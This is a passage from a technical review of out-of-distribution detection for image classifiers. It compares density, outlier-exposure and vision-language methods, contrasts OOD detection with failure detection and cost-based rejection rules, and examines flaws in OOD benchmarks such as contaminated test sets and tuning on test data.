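With the centre at 0, the model matches the ID data exactly and the AUROC is about 0.855. The AUROC is limited because the model gives an ID value of −2 the same score as an OOD value of 2, although almost no OOD values are that low. Moving the centre left makes low values look less unusual. As the centre moves towards minus infinity, the AUROC rises to about 0.921, even though the model fits the ID data worse and worse.

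The example does not mean that developers should prefer bad models. Had the OOD values been centred on −2, the shifted model's AUROC would have been 0.079, while the correct model would still have achieved 0.855. The shifted model did well only because it was wrong in a convenient direction. The best possible score uses the ratio

p(x | OOD) / p(x)

which says how much more common a value is among OOD inputs than among ID inputs. In the example, this ratio rises steadily from left to right, so the best detector simply ranks values by size. A generative model trained on ID data supplies only the bottom half of the ratio.

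An accurate density model can also capture differences that are irrelevant to the detector's purpose. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If cats and dogs are equally common, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. An accurate model would therefore rate an ordinary dog as far more unusual than an ordinary cat, even though this difference doesn't help detect foxes.

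Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real networks. The Mahalanobis score is in effect a density model of the features, with one bell-shaped cluster per class. As they gradually replaced the covariance matrix estimated from ImageNet with one that treats every direction alike, the model fitted the ID data less well, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. Balachandran suggests that this happens because the inverse covariance gives most weight to directions in which the training data hardly varies. These directions may contain little of the difference between ID and OOD inputs, and small errors in estimating them have large effects on the score.

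Generative detectors work on some kinds of data. Li and colleagues found that a modern image generator did very badly on textures but reasonably well on photographs of plants. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports that a generative detector worked well on recordings of brain activity, where MSP barely separated ID from OOD inputs. A developer therefore has to test whether density is a useful score for a particular kind of data.

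### Adding information about outliers

OOD detection requires some assumption about OOD inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that no method can learn to detect OOD inputs in general, even if ID and OOD inputs never overlap. Any finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and without further assumptions, an input that falls in a gap could be either ID or OOD.

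They also prove that detection becomes possible if every OOD input lies more than some known distance τ from all ID inputs. A detector that accepts inputs within τ of a training example and rejects the rest will then never accept an OOD input, and its false alarms will become rarer as the training set grows. This is essentially a nearest-neighbour detector, so the proof gives distance scores some theoretical support. But the gap has to exist in the space where the detector measures distance, and Li and colleagues' experiment found no gap between the features of cats and dogs.

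Developers can also supply examples of outliers. In outlier exposure, the classifier trains on its usual images and on a large, varied set of others, for which the target is an equal share for every class:

total loss = loss on ID images + α × loss on outliers

The constant α sets how much the outliers count. Liu and colleagues' version instead penalises high energy on ID images and low energy on outliers. For a CIFAR-10 network without fine-tuning, the average FPR95 was 51% with MSP and 33% with energy. Fine-tuning with outliers from a huge collection of small web images lowered it to 8.5% with ordinary outlier exposure and 3.3% with the energy version.

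The results of outlier exposure, which trains a detector on example outliers, depend on how closely those examples resemble the outliers that turn up later. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) warned in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* that the two may differ in use, and that simple tests can make detectors look better than they are. When Li and colleagues applied outlier exposure to a CIFAR-10 network, it improved detection on most of their datasets but not on handwritten digits, probably because digits look very unlike the natural photographs used as outliers.

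It also lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10 points under covariate shift, for example on blurred or noisy pictures of the ten familiar classes. A network trained to give low confidence on many kinds of unusual images may also give low confidence on a dog in fog. Liu and colleagues, who briefly fine-tuned an existing network, report similar accuracy on ordinary test images before and after, so the loss may depend on the training procedure. Their figure does not cover shifted images, which matter most if the system has to keep working in bad weather.

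A more direct approach is to give the classifier an extra class, so that it can label an image "cat", "dog" or "other". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly classified bottles and cans as "other", since they resemble cups. It did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything in the "other" class.

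Getting example outliers is less of an obstacle when the likely outliers are known. A factory may have recordings of earlier machine faults, and a skin clinic can photograph rulers and ink marks. *AP-OOD* (2026), which includes machine faults among its examples, argues that a detector should use however many outliers are available. Li and colleagues accept that adding a class for outliers can work if its examples represent what the system will meet. They doubt that anyone can collect such examples for a self-driving car, because each surprise may be different.

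### Larger models and lists of outlier names

The most common reply to the critique is that larger networks, trained on more varied data, learn features that distinguish many more things. A network that has learned about foxes as well as cats and dogs is less likely to confuse the three. Li and colleagues' own results partly support this. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR95 of the maximum-logit score was 80% for ResNet-50, a standard older network, and 45% for the largest version of DINOv2, a network pretrained on a vast image collection.

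But even on the largest DINOv2 model, the oracle had an AUROC below 0.95, and the best real detector did worse. Larger training sets also complicate the comparison because they may contain the supposed outliers. Scores on ImageNet-OOD rose sharply for networks whose pretraining had included ImageNet's parent collection, the source of the test images.

Newer networks have improved the figures further. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong recent classifier. The best detector for each dataset had an FPR95 of 19% on ImageNet-OOD and 1% on a set of plant photographs. These figures are optimistic because a developer would have to choose the detector before seeing the test results, and because EVA02-L was also trained on the parent collection.

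The same researchers then built a much harder test from 655 images that ImageNet's makers had wrongly placed in one of its 1,000 classes, such as a fish called a Denison barb labeled "electric ray". The best result from any of eight classifiers was an FPR95 of 64%, which means that a network with 6.7 billion parameters accepted nearly two-thirds of the unfamiliar images. ResNet-50, with about 26 million parameters, had an FPR95 of 80%. These images are unusually difficult, but a wrong label is easiest to believe on near-OOD inputs like them.

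Vision-language models offer another way to use large-scale training. The best known, CLIP, learned from 400 million images paired with text, according to *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026). It places images and words in the same space, so it can classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of the classes. Suppose the classes are "cat" and "dog", and a photograph of a fox has a similarity of 0.22 to "cat" and 0.25 to "dog". The usual method divides each similarity by 0.01 and applies softmax, which gives "dog" a share of 95%. Maximum concept matching, a detector that uses the largest share as its score, has the same weakness as MSP.

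Language makes a simple remedy possible. A method called NegLabel adds names of things outside the known classes and measures how much of the total they account for:

s(x) = 1 − (sum for known names) / (sum for known names + sum for extra names)

Each sum adds e^(similarity/0.01) over its names. If the list of extra names includes "fox", with a similarity of 0.28, then "cat" and "dog" together account for only 5% of the total, so the score is 0.95 and the detector rejects the photograph. The extra names stand in for the missing numerator of the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x), so this score comes closer than the others to what Li and colleagues ask for.

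It works only if the list contains something close to the unfamiliar object. Rozumnyi and colleagues kept the models fixed and changed the list, using their difficult images as the test:

| Extra names | FPR95, best model | FPR95, average of eight models |
|---|---|---|
| None (best logit score) | 72% | 78% |
| Dictionary words unlike any known class | 69% | 75% |
| Close relatives of each class, listed by a language model | 51% | 59% |
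| The true names of the unfamiliar objects | 6% | 14% |

The original method picks dictionary words that are far from every known class. This avoids rejecting images of known classes but leaves out the closely related unknown classes that cause the most trouble. Asking a language model for 20 classes related to each known class helped much more. Using the true names of the unknown classes nearly solved detection, but nobody could use that list in practice.

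This answers the half of the critique about overlapping features. The largest vision-language models have features that separate nearly all of these unfamiliar images from familiar ones, so overlap is no longer the main obstacle, as it was for the cat, aeroplane and truck network. The detector still lacks information about which differences matter. A language model can supply some of it, since someone building a dog classifier can list foxes, wolves and jackals in advance. Even with the best such list, though, the detector missed about half of the difficult images.

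## Unusual inputs and wrong predictions are different things

Even a detector that caught every unfamiliar image would let some wrong answers through, because classifiers make mistakes on familiar images too. It would also reject some correct answers, since a classifier can often handle a change in lighting or weather. In failure detection, which is the job of the out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitors mentioned earlier, the detector should reject every input the classifier gets wrong, whatever the reason, and accept the rest.

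### Familiar or not, right or wrong

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, compare the set of ID inputs with the model scope, the set of all inputs that the classifier labels correctly. The two sets overlap but do not match, which leaves four possibilities for a cat-and-dog classifier:

| Photograph | Classifier's answer | Perfect OOD detector | Perfect failure detector |
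|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in daylight (ID) | "Dog", correct | Accepts | Accepts |
| Long-haired cat in daylight (ID) | "Dog", wrong | Accepts | Rejects |
| Dog in the dark (OOD) | "Dog", correct | Rejects | Accepts |
| Fox (OOD) | "Dog", wrong | Rejects | Rejects |

Even a perfect OOD detector lets the long-haired cat through, so the cat remains a hazard. Flagging the dark dog reduces availability, because the system discards a correct answer and triggers its fallback unnecessarily. Flagging the fox cannot cause that problem, since the classifier has no correct answer to give.

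The model scope, meaning the inputs a classifier gets right, differs between classifiers. If developers retrain the network, it will make different mistakes, so a perfect failure detector would have to reject different inputs. Whether an image is OOD, however, depends only on the training data. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) criticises OOD research for stating that its purpose is to catch a classifier's mistakes while testing detectors against an "outlier" label that doesn't depend on the classifier's predictions.

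The model scope, meaning the inputs a model classifies correctly, is also easier to define than the set of OOD inputs. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images for a network that was 94% accurate on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell to 80% at twice the normal brightness, 55% at three times and 38% at four times. Anyone with the correct labels can check whether each prediction was right, but nobody can say at which step the images became OOD. Even checking predictions becomes doubtful at extreme brightness, where some images are so washed out that they arguably no longer show a dog.

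### Simulating a perfect OOD detector

Guérin and colleagues then measured how many of a classifier's errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They used three sets of familiar images: CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100 with its 100 classes, and a collection of house numbers. They paired each with nine OOD sets: three of unfamiliar classes, three of brightened, blurred or pixelated test images, and three of images altered by an adversarial attack. With two networks for each pairing, this made 54 combinations.

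The researchers knew which images were OOD, so they simulated a perfect detector by rejecting exactly those images. On unfamiliar classes, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in at least half of the combinations tested. Under the other kinds of shift, it missed a larger share and also rejected many correct answers.

Every error the detector missed was on a familiar image, so the classifier's accuracy on familiar images explains much of the result. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) used networks from the same source and reported accuracies of 92–93% on CIFAR-10 but only 73% on CIFAR-100. Suppose a test has 100 familiar and 100 novel images, and every prediction on a novel image counts as an error. If the classifier gets 7 familiar images wrong, a perfect OOD detector catches 100 of the 107 errors, or 93%. If it gets 27 wrong, the detector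 catches 100 of 127, or 79%.

The detector catches a smaller share of errors under covariate shift for the same reason. At three times the normal brightness, the CIFAR-10 network makes about 45 errors per 100 images, compared with 6 per 100 on the originals. In an equal mixture of the two, rejecting all the bright images removes about 88% of the errors, but the network had classified 55% of the rejected images correctly.

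Changing the target also changed how real monitors compared. Guérin and colleagues tested six, including maximum softmax probability (MSP), energy and Mahalanobis distance. Another of the six, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects any image whose features fall outside them. It caught the largest share of the classifier's errors, but it had no such lead when the target was OOD images. The comparison overstates how well the other five would work in practice, because the researchers gave each the threshold that worked best on its test data, and a developer would not know that threshold.

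If the goal is to catch errors, it may also be better to fit the monitor only to training images that the classifier gets right. Developers usually fit it to all of them, including the few that the classifier still gets wrong after training, and these few can greatly enlarge the boxes. When Guérin and colleagues left those images out, Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%, and the share of its alarms that were correct barely changed.

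### The share of novel inputs

The figure of 93% would be very different if novel images were rarer. Let π be the share of inputs that are novel and a the classifier's accuracy on familiar inputs. A perfect novelty detector catches all the errors on novel inputs and none of the others:

share of errors caught = π / (π + (1 − π)(1 − a))

For a classifier that is 94% accurate on familiar inputs, 10,000 inputs give these results:

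| Novel inputs | Errors on novel inputs | Errors on familiar inputs | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 300 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 540 | 65% |
| 100 | 100 | 594 | 14% |
| 10 | 10 | 599 | 2% |

The detector looks like an almost complete safeguard when half the inputs are novel, but it catches only 100 of 694 errors when 1% are novel. A failure detector that caught only half the errors of each kind would catch 347 of those 694, although it would probably also reject some correct answers.

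Among the inputs that the perfect detector accepts, the error rate is 6% in every row. Without the detector, the error rate would be 53% in the top row but only 6.9% when 1% of inputs are novel. Benchmarks tend to resemble the top row. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) say in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* that the share of OOD images in the standard datasets is unrealistically high, sometimes more than half.

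An error count gives every error equal weight, so it can understate the value of novelty detection. A car that mistakes one kind of van for another may still drive correctly, but a car that has no label for an overturned lorry may drive into it. If each error on a novel input did 100 times as much harm as an error on a familiar one, the 100 novel errors in the third row would account for 94% of the total harm. A developer therefore needs to know how much harm each kind of error does, as well as how often it occurs.

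### Grading the same scores against errors

The ten invented scores from earlier show how much a detector's AUROC can depend on what it is meant to detect. The detector had an AUROC of 0.84 at separating foxes and aeroplanes from cats and dogs, and most of the pairs it ranked wrongly involved one strange cat with a score of 0.70. Suppose the classifier mislabels that cat and gets the other four familiar photographs right. Counting the foxes and aeroplanes, there are now six errors and four correct answers. The detector ranks 23 of the 24 pairs correctly, so its AUROC for failure detection is 0.96. If the classifier instead mislabels the familiar photograph with a score of 0.05, the detector ranks only 16 pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.67.

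If a detector rejects a cat image that the classifier mislabeled, an OOD benchmark counts a false alarm, even though the rejection would prevent a wrong answer in deployment. A detector can therefore improve its OOD score by accepting more of the classifier's mistakes. According to *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), this accounts for much of newer detectors' gains over MSP on older benchmarks. MSP was still better at detecting wrong answers, and the paper warns that the newer detectors let more of them through.

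Krumpl and colleagues measured this trade-off in 56 ImageNet networks. The table gives the AUROC of three detectors on three tasks. The GRAM detector uses statistics of the activations in many layers of the network.

| Detector | Wrong from right answers, familiar images only | OOD from correctly classified familiar images | OOD from misclassified familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
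| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

GRAM had the second-best average rank of the 21 detectors at finding OOD images, but it was no better than chance at telling the classifier's wrong answers from its right ones on familiar images. Developers who chose it from an OOD ranking would get no protection against errors on familiar images. MSP ranked much lower for OOD detection because it confuses misclassified familiar images with OOD ones.

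Other work has also found that misclassified familiar inputs can be hard to distinguish from OOD inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024), every detector tested was much better at separating OOD images from correctly classified familiar images than from misclassified ones. *TrustLoRA* (2025) cites evidence that a classifier's uncertainty on its own mistakes closely resembles its uncertainty on novel classes.

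This confusion does no harm if the system responds to both in the same way, for example by asking a person. Trying to detect wrong predictions instead of unusual inputs also weakens Li and colleagues' objection that confidence scores flag ambiguous familiar images. A failure detector should flag many of those images, because the classifier is likely to get them wrong. Their other objection, that the classifier labels some novel objects confidently, applies to both goals.

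### When a rejection is worth its cost

The best rule for rejecting inputs follows from comparing two costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs L and a rejection costs c, in whatever units the developers choose. If the system accepts an input x, it pays L when the answer is wrong and nothing when it is right, so the expected cost is the probability of error times L. If it rejects the input, it pays c. It should therefore

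reject x if P(wrong | x) × L > c

If a wrong answer has a loss of 100 and handing the input to a person has a loss of 5, the system should hand over any input it has more than a 5% chance of getting wrong.

When every OOD input is novel, an answer can be wrong because the class is unknown or because the classifier has confused two known classes. The probability of error splits accordingly:

P(wrong | x) = P(novel | x) + P(familiar | x) × r(x)

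Here r(x) is the probability that the classifier is wrong about x if x belongs to a known class. The probability of novelty depends on the overall share of novel inputs, π, and on the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x) introduced earlier, known as the likelihood ratio and written here as g(x):

P(novel | x) = π g(x) / (π g(x) + 1 − π)

OOD detection alone has a simpler solution. By a classic result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, ranking inputs by g(x) catches the most OOD inputs for any given rate of false alarms. That ranking ignores r(x), so it can disagree with the ranking by probability of error. Take two invented photographs:

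| | Half-hidden pet | Dog in a costume |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio g(x) | 0.1 | 3 |
| Error if the class is known, r(x) | 40% | 1% |
| Probability of error if 1% of inputs are novel | 40% | 4% |
| Probability of error if 50% of inputs are novel | 45% | 75% |

The half-hidden pet looks like many of the training photographs, but it could be a cat or a dog. The dog in a costume looks unusual, but if it belongs to a known class, the classifier will almost certainly get it right. The ideal OOD detector always ranks the costumed dog as more suspicious than the pet. With a rejection threshold of 5% and few novel inputs, the system should reject the pet and accept the costumed dog. If half the inputs are novel, it should reject both.

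Franc and colleagues derive a general version of the rule in which the costs can differ for familiar and OOD inputs. With the cost of an ordinary mistake set to 1, the system should reject x if

r(x) + (cost of answering an OOD input − cost of rejecting it) × π/(1 − π) × g(x) > cost of rejecting a familiar input

The left-hand side adds a score for ordinary mistakes to a score for novelty, weighted by the costs and π. In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023), Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues derive a rule of the same form and point out that older results are special cases of it. Without OOD inputs, the novelty term disappears and the rule is to reject whenever the classifier is too likely to be wrong, as C. K. Chow showed in 1970. If ordinary mistakes do not count, the rule depends only on the likelihood ratio.

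Narasimhan and colleagues also show that MSP can fail completely as an estimate of the whole sum. In their example, all the known classes are equally likely for every input. The largest softmax probability is therefore always the same, so it can't help identify inputs from a class missing from the training data.

The split into two terms assumes that OOD inputs have no correct answer, so every prediction on them is wrong. A dark photograph of a dog does have a correct answer, so developers would have to replace that assumption with the classifier's actual error rate on dark photographs. The original comparison between the probability of error and the penalty for rejecting still applies.

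### Combining the two scores

In selective classification, a classifier can abstain and is judged by its error rate on the inputs it accepts. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) extends the task to include OOD inputs, since detecting them is meant to protect the quality of the predictions. The classifier should then abstain both on OOD inputs and on familiar inputs it would get wrong. The proposed method combines maximum softmax probability (MSP) with another score aimed at OOD inputs.

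Franc and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show why a single score is not enough. Three known classes have centres at −1, 1 and 3, and a narrow cluster of OOD inputs is also centred on 3. The system must accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. Ranking by the likelihood ratio gives the highest possible AUROC for OOD detection, 0.88, but the classifier is wrong on 15.7% of the familiar inputs it accepts. Ranking by r(x) alone cannot meet both limits. The best weighted sum of the two scores meets them with an error rate of 13.3%.

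The likelihood ratio does badly here because it rejects inputs near 3, where the classifier is usually right about familiar inputs. It also keeps many inputs from the borders between classes, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes.

A similar conflict appeared on real images. Franc and colleagues tested detectors on a classifier of handwritten digits, with pictures of letters as the OOD inputs. Of six single detectors, ViM had the highest AUROC, 0.983, and MSP the lowest, 0.936. But when each detector accepted 80% of the digits, the classifier's error rate on the accepted digits was 0.19% with ViM and 0.014% with MSP. Both rates are low because the task is easy, but ViM let through about 14 times as many errors. Adding the ViM and MSP scores gave an AUROC of 0.987 and kept the error rate at 0.014%.

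The size of the benefit depends on how well developers can estimate g(x). Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) tested combined scores on ImageNet in *SCOD*. They averaged the error rate on accepted familiar images and the share of OOD images accepted, across all acceptance levels, so lower is better. On one difficult OOD set, MSP alone got 17.5%, an estimate of the likelihood ratio alone got 14.1%, and a score that added the two got 6.1%.

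That estimate came from a classifier trained on actual OOD images, which developers rarely have. A more practical version learned from an unlabelled mixture of familiar and OOD images, like those a deployed system might record, and scored 6.4%. Half of the mixture in this test was OOD, and the method can only learn about the kinds of OOD image that the system records. Adding a standard OOD detector to MSP helped far less. The best of three such sums scored 17.4%, almost the same as MSP alone.

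*Optimal Zero-shot Regret Minimization for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Gomes and Romanelli, 2025) likewise warns that combined systems depend heavily on the choice of detectors. Each detector's performance varies with the data, so a poor choice can undo the benefit. The formula for the best rule specifies which two quantities to estimate, but developers still have to find estimates that work on their own data.

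### Fourteen methods ranked by different tasks

Which method looks best in a comparison can also depend on the choice of target. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen ways of estimating a network's uncertainty, including ensembles, on tasks that included OOD detection, selective classification without OOD inputs, and identifying inputs with high regret. Regret is the part of the expected error that the best possible classifier would avoid.

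Suppose 60% of people say that a blurry picture shows a cat and 40% say a dog. If their answers reflect the true odds, the best possible classifier answers "cat" and is wrong 40% of the time. A classifier that answers "dog" is wrong 60% of the time, so its regret, the difference between its error rate and the best possible one, is 20 percentage points. Measuring regret requires many labels for each image. CIFAR-10H, one of the datasets, provides about fifty human labels for each of 10,000 photographs.

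Paplhám and colleagues compared the OOD and regret rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation was 0.18 for near-OOD images and 0.04 for far-OOD images. Regret rankings from two training runs had a correlation of 0.93, so noise alone does not explain the low values.

These figures are indirect evidence about failure detection because regret differs from error. But the ranking for selective classification, which depends on total error, correlated at 0.96 with the regret ranking. A method's OOD rank was therefore a poor guide to how well it would catch errors on CIFAR-10H.

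The mismatch was smaller on some other data. In a group of image collections that included plankton and tree species, the median correlation between the OOD and regret rankings was 0.21. For a network that estimates age from face photographs, it was 0.64 with near-OOD images and 0.47 with far-OOD ones. An OOD benchmark may be a reasonable guide for one application and nearly useless for another, and developers cannot tell which without measuring errors.

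Paplhám and colleagues also built an artificial problem, predicting a curve from noisy measurements, in which they knew the best possible score for every task. The best score for OOD detection rejected inputs where training data was scarce, the best for selective prediction rejected those where the measurements were noisiest, and the best for regret rejected those where the model's curve was furthest from the true one. These were largely different inputs, so better estimates would not have made the scores reject the same ones.

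### The case for detecting novelty anyway

Defenders of OOD detection can reply that developers can't label errors in advance for conditions nobody has seen. To learn how often a classifier fails in thick smoke, developers need labelled pictures taken in thick smoke. As Dang and colleagues point out, if developers had examples of the threats a network will face, they would normally add them to its training data. An estimate of r(x) based on clear pictures may be badly wrong in smoke, but an OOD detector can raise an alarm without estimating what the classifier will do there.

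Guérin and colleagues argue that OOD detection and failure detection differ only in how researchers evaluate a monitor. Developers can fit the same monitor to the same training data for either purpose, without any examples of failures. Benchmark images already have labels, so checking whether the classifier got them right takes little extra work. Guérin and colleagues also recommend including OOD images in tests of failure detection, which researchers rarely do.

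This is a good argument for grading monitors by errors, but developers cannot use it to predict what will happen in conditions that the benchmark leaves out. OOD detectors have no guarantee there either. *SCOD* proves that no method using only familiar data can come close to the best combined rule for every possible kind of ID and OOD input. The reason is the same as in the earlier impossibility result for OOD detection.

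Another reply is that a correct answer far from the training data may be luck. Guérin and colleagues' network was right 38% of the time at four times the normal brightness. A test of failure detection counts rejecting any of those correct answers as a mistake, even though the system may have no way to tell them from the wrong ones at run time. Narasimhan and colleagues say the purpose of OOD detection is to abstain where it is unreasonable to expect the classifier to generalise. On that view, the system should reject such an input even if the answer happens to be right.

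The cost rule accounts for lucky correct answers because it uses the probability of error before anyone knows the outcome. If all the very bright images have about a 62% chance of error, the system should reject all of them unless rejecting an image does a lot of harm. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for the correct answers at twice the normal brightness, where the network was right 80% of the time and guessing among ten classes would be right only 10% of the time. Rejecting all of those images would discard many correct answers. But developers can distinguish luck from reliable performance only in conditions they have tested, and a few correct answers in untested conditions are poor evidence that the next one will be right.

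Dario and colleagues therefore treat an OOD input as a threat, something that could cause a failure but might not. This gives the two kinds of monitor different jobs. A failure detector estimates the chance of error in conditions where developers have been able to check its estimates, and an OOD detector warns when the system has left those conditions. If the system rejects an input whenever either detector raises an alarm, it catches errors that either would miss alone, but it also has the false alarms of both.

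## How benchmarks are built, and whether high scores go with fewer undetected errors

Most benchmarks test whether a detector can tell which dataset an image came from, but a deployed system needs the detector to catch the classifier's wrong answers. A higher score makes the system safer only if fewer errors also get past the detector.

### One dataset is familiar and the rest are not

To build a benchmark, researchers choose one labelled dataset as in-distribution and several others as out-of-distribution. They train a classifier on part of the in-distribution dataset, run test images from all the datasets through each detector, and rank the detectors by AUROC or FPR95. An image counts as in-distribution or out-of-distribution according to the dataset it comes from, so nobody has to judge images individually.

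The usual small benchmark uses CIFAR-10. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues trained on its 50,000 training images and tested on 9,000 others. The near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and a shrunken version of ImageNet, and the far-OOD sets are the digits, textures and scenery mentioned earlier. A second test swaps the roles of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For ImageNet, the near-OOD sets are NINCO, described below, and SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from ImageNet's larger parent collection. The far-OOD sets are plants, textures and a varied collection called OpenImage-O.

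Before OpenOOD, each paper tended to use its own datasets. Zhang and colleagues looked at more than 100 papers and found no consistent pattern, so readers could rarely compare results across papers. The first version of OpenOOD, in 2022, mostly used small images. Version 1.5 tested nearly 40 methods on the full ImageNet and added a 200-class version that takes less compute. The project's website, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, now has six leaderboards. Researchers still use the benchmark regularly. For example, *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) tested a new detector on 38 networks in each of five OpenOOD settings.

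The best near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet in Zhang and colleagues' comparison was 0.82. Rozumnyi and colleagues recently reported much higher best AUROCs for EVA02-L on two other test sets: 0.958 on ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen because they fooled an older network, and 0.962 on ImageNet-OOD. The best AUROC for the same model on their own set of mislabelled ImageNet images was 0.842.

### Familiar objects in the unfamiliar images

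OOD benchmarks assume that their OOD images contain no objects from the classifier's training classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked this for ImageNet by inspecting 400 random images from each of the popular OOD sets. They counted an image as in-distribution if it showed an object from any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, even in the background.

| OOD test set | Images showing an ImageNet object |
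|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap is visible in the class names, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. The rest occurs when an image happens to contain an object from an ImageNet class, such as a zebra in a picture labelled as a "striped" texture.

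OOD test images that also contain objects from ImageNet classes penalise good classifiers. One such image shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, with oranges behind it. A strong network confidently recognised the oranges, so the benchmark counted the image as a missed detection. A weaker network guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, and the benchmark counted that as a success.

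Contamination also limits the score any detector can get. If a perfect detector scores the 41.6% of SSB-hard images with known objects like other familiar images, it accepts 95% of them at the FPR95 threshold. Its FPR95 is then about 40%, and its AUROC about 0.79 instead of 1. SSB-hard is still one of the two near-OOD sets for ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5, so wrong labels may account for some of the apparent difficulty of near-OOD detection on that benchmark.

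Removing familiar images also changes comparisons between detectors. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed them from their Species sample, FPR95 fell by about 26 percentage points for MSP and 33 for Mahalanobis distance. The effect is smaller on ImageNet-O but persists with current networks. Rozumnyi and colleagues report that EVA02-L's best FPR95 was 18.0% on the full set and 12.3% on a cleaned sample.

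Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves and dropped any doubtful ones. Later papers have used NINCO, including *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). Choosing the classes still requires judgement, because nobody can draw a random sample from all the inputs a classifier might receive.

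Inspecting images is not enough to determine which ones are out-of-distribution for vision-language models, which are trained on huge collections of captioned pictures. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) points out that these models recognise many things beyond the label list of any one task, which undermines the assumption that researchers can fix the boundary between known and unknown in advance. The paper tested 37 models and variants and found that they still had widespread difficulty with unfamiliar concepts.

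### New objects or a new look

Most of NINCO's images come from outside ImageNet, many from a website where people post wildlife sightings. They may therefore differ from ImageNet in style as well as content, and a detector could score well by responding to style alone. *ImageNet-OOD* tries to separate style from content with a dataset of the same name, which contains 31,807 images from 637 classes. All the images come from ImageNet's parent collection, whose makers gathered images in the same way.

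William Yang, Byron Zhang and Olga Russakovsky, who built the dataset, first removed every class above or below an ImageNet class in the label hierarchy. For instance, they removed "frozen dessert" because ImageNet has "ice cream". They also removed all living things, because biological and everyday categories overlap in ways the hierarchy does not record. The resulting dataset is cleaner but cannot be used to test how a detector handles an unknown animal.

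They then tested nine detectors on 13 networks. The table gives average AUROCs for three of the detectors. ASH deletes most of the activations in a late layer of the network before computing its score.

| Task | MSP | ViM | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O against ImageNet | 0.846 | 0.889 | 0.901 |
| ImageNet-OOD against ImageNet | 0.798 | 0.798 | 0.795 |
| ImageNet-OOD against known classes in other styles | 0.480 | 0.359 | 0.462 |

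ViM and ASH clearly beat MSP on OpenImage-O, which comes from a different source, but none of the nine detectors beat MSP by as much as one percentage point on ImageNet-OOD. In the last row, where the familiar images are cartoons and other renderings of known classes, ViM scored a rendering as more unusual than a photograph of an unknown class about 64% of the time.

A single photograph of an ostrich shows the same sensitivity. A network classified it correctly, and ViM rated it more normal than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. When the photograph was zoomed in, the network still classified it as an ostrich with 98% confidence, but ViM rated it more normal than only 62% of those images.

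Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also applied detectors to networks with random weights. An untrained network has no training distribution, so the AUROC should be about 0.5, as it was on ImageNet-OOD. But the detectors rated blurred images as unusual and noisy ones as normal, so part of their response to image quality does not depend on what a network has learned.

### Tuning on the test, and rankings that move

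Many detectors have settings that must be chosen, such as k in the nearest-neighbour score. Zhang and colleagues list several well-known papers in which these settings were tuned on the same OOD images used for the reported results. That makes the results too optimistic, because a developer does not have the unexpected inputs a detector will meet in deployment. The first version of OpenOOD had a related fault, since some of the outliers it supplied for training belonged to the same classes as its test outliers.

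OpenOOD version 1.5 provides separate OOD images for tuning, from classes that do not appear in the test sets. But the tuning images for ImageNet come from OpenImage-O, which is also the source of one test set, so a detector can still benefit from settings that suit that collection.

Outlier exposure also benefits when the test images resemble its training outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, it had a near-OOD AUROC of 0.88, against 0.81 for the best detector that needs no special training. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the resemblance between the training outliers and one of the near-OOD test sets. On far-OOD images, which look quite different from those outliers, its AUROC was 0.81, and several methods that use no outliers did better.

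The order of the detectors also depends on the familiar dataset, as these AUROCs from OpenOOD v1.5 show:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
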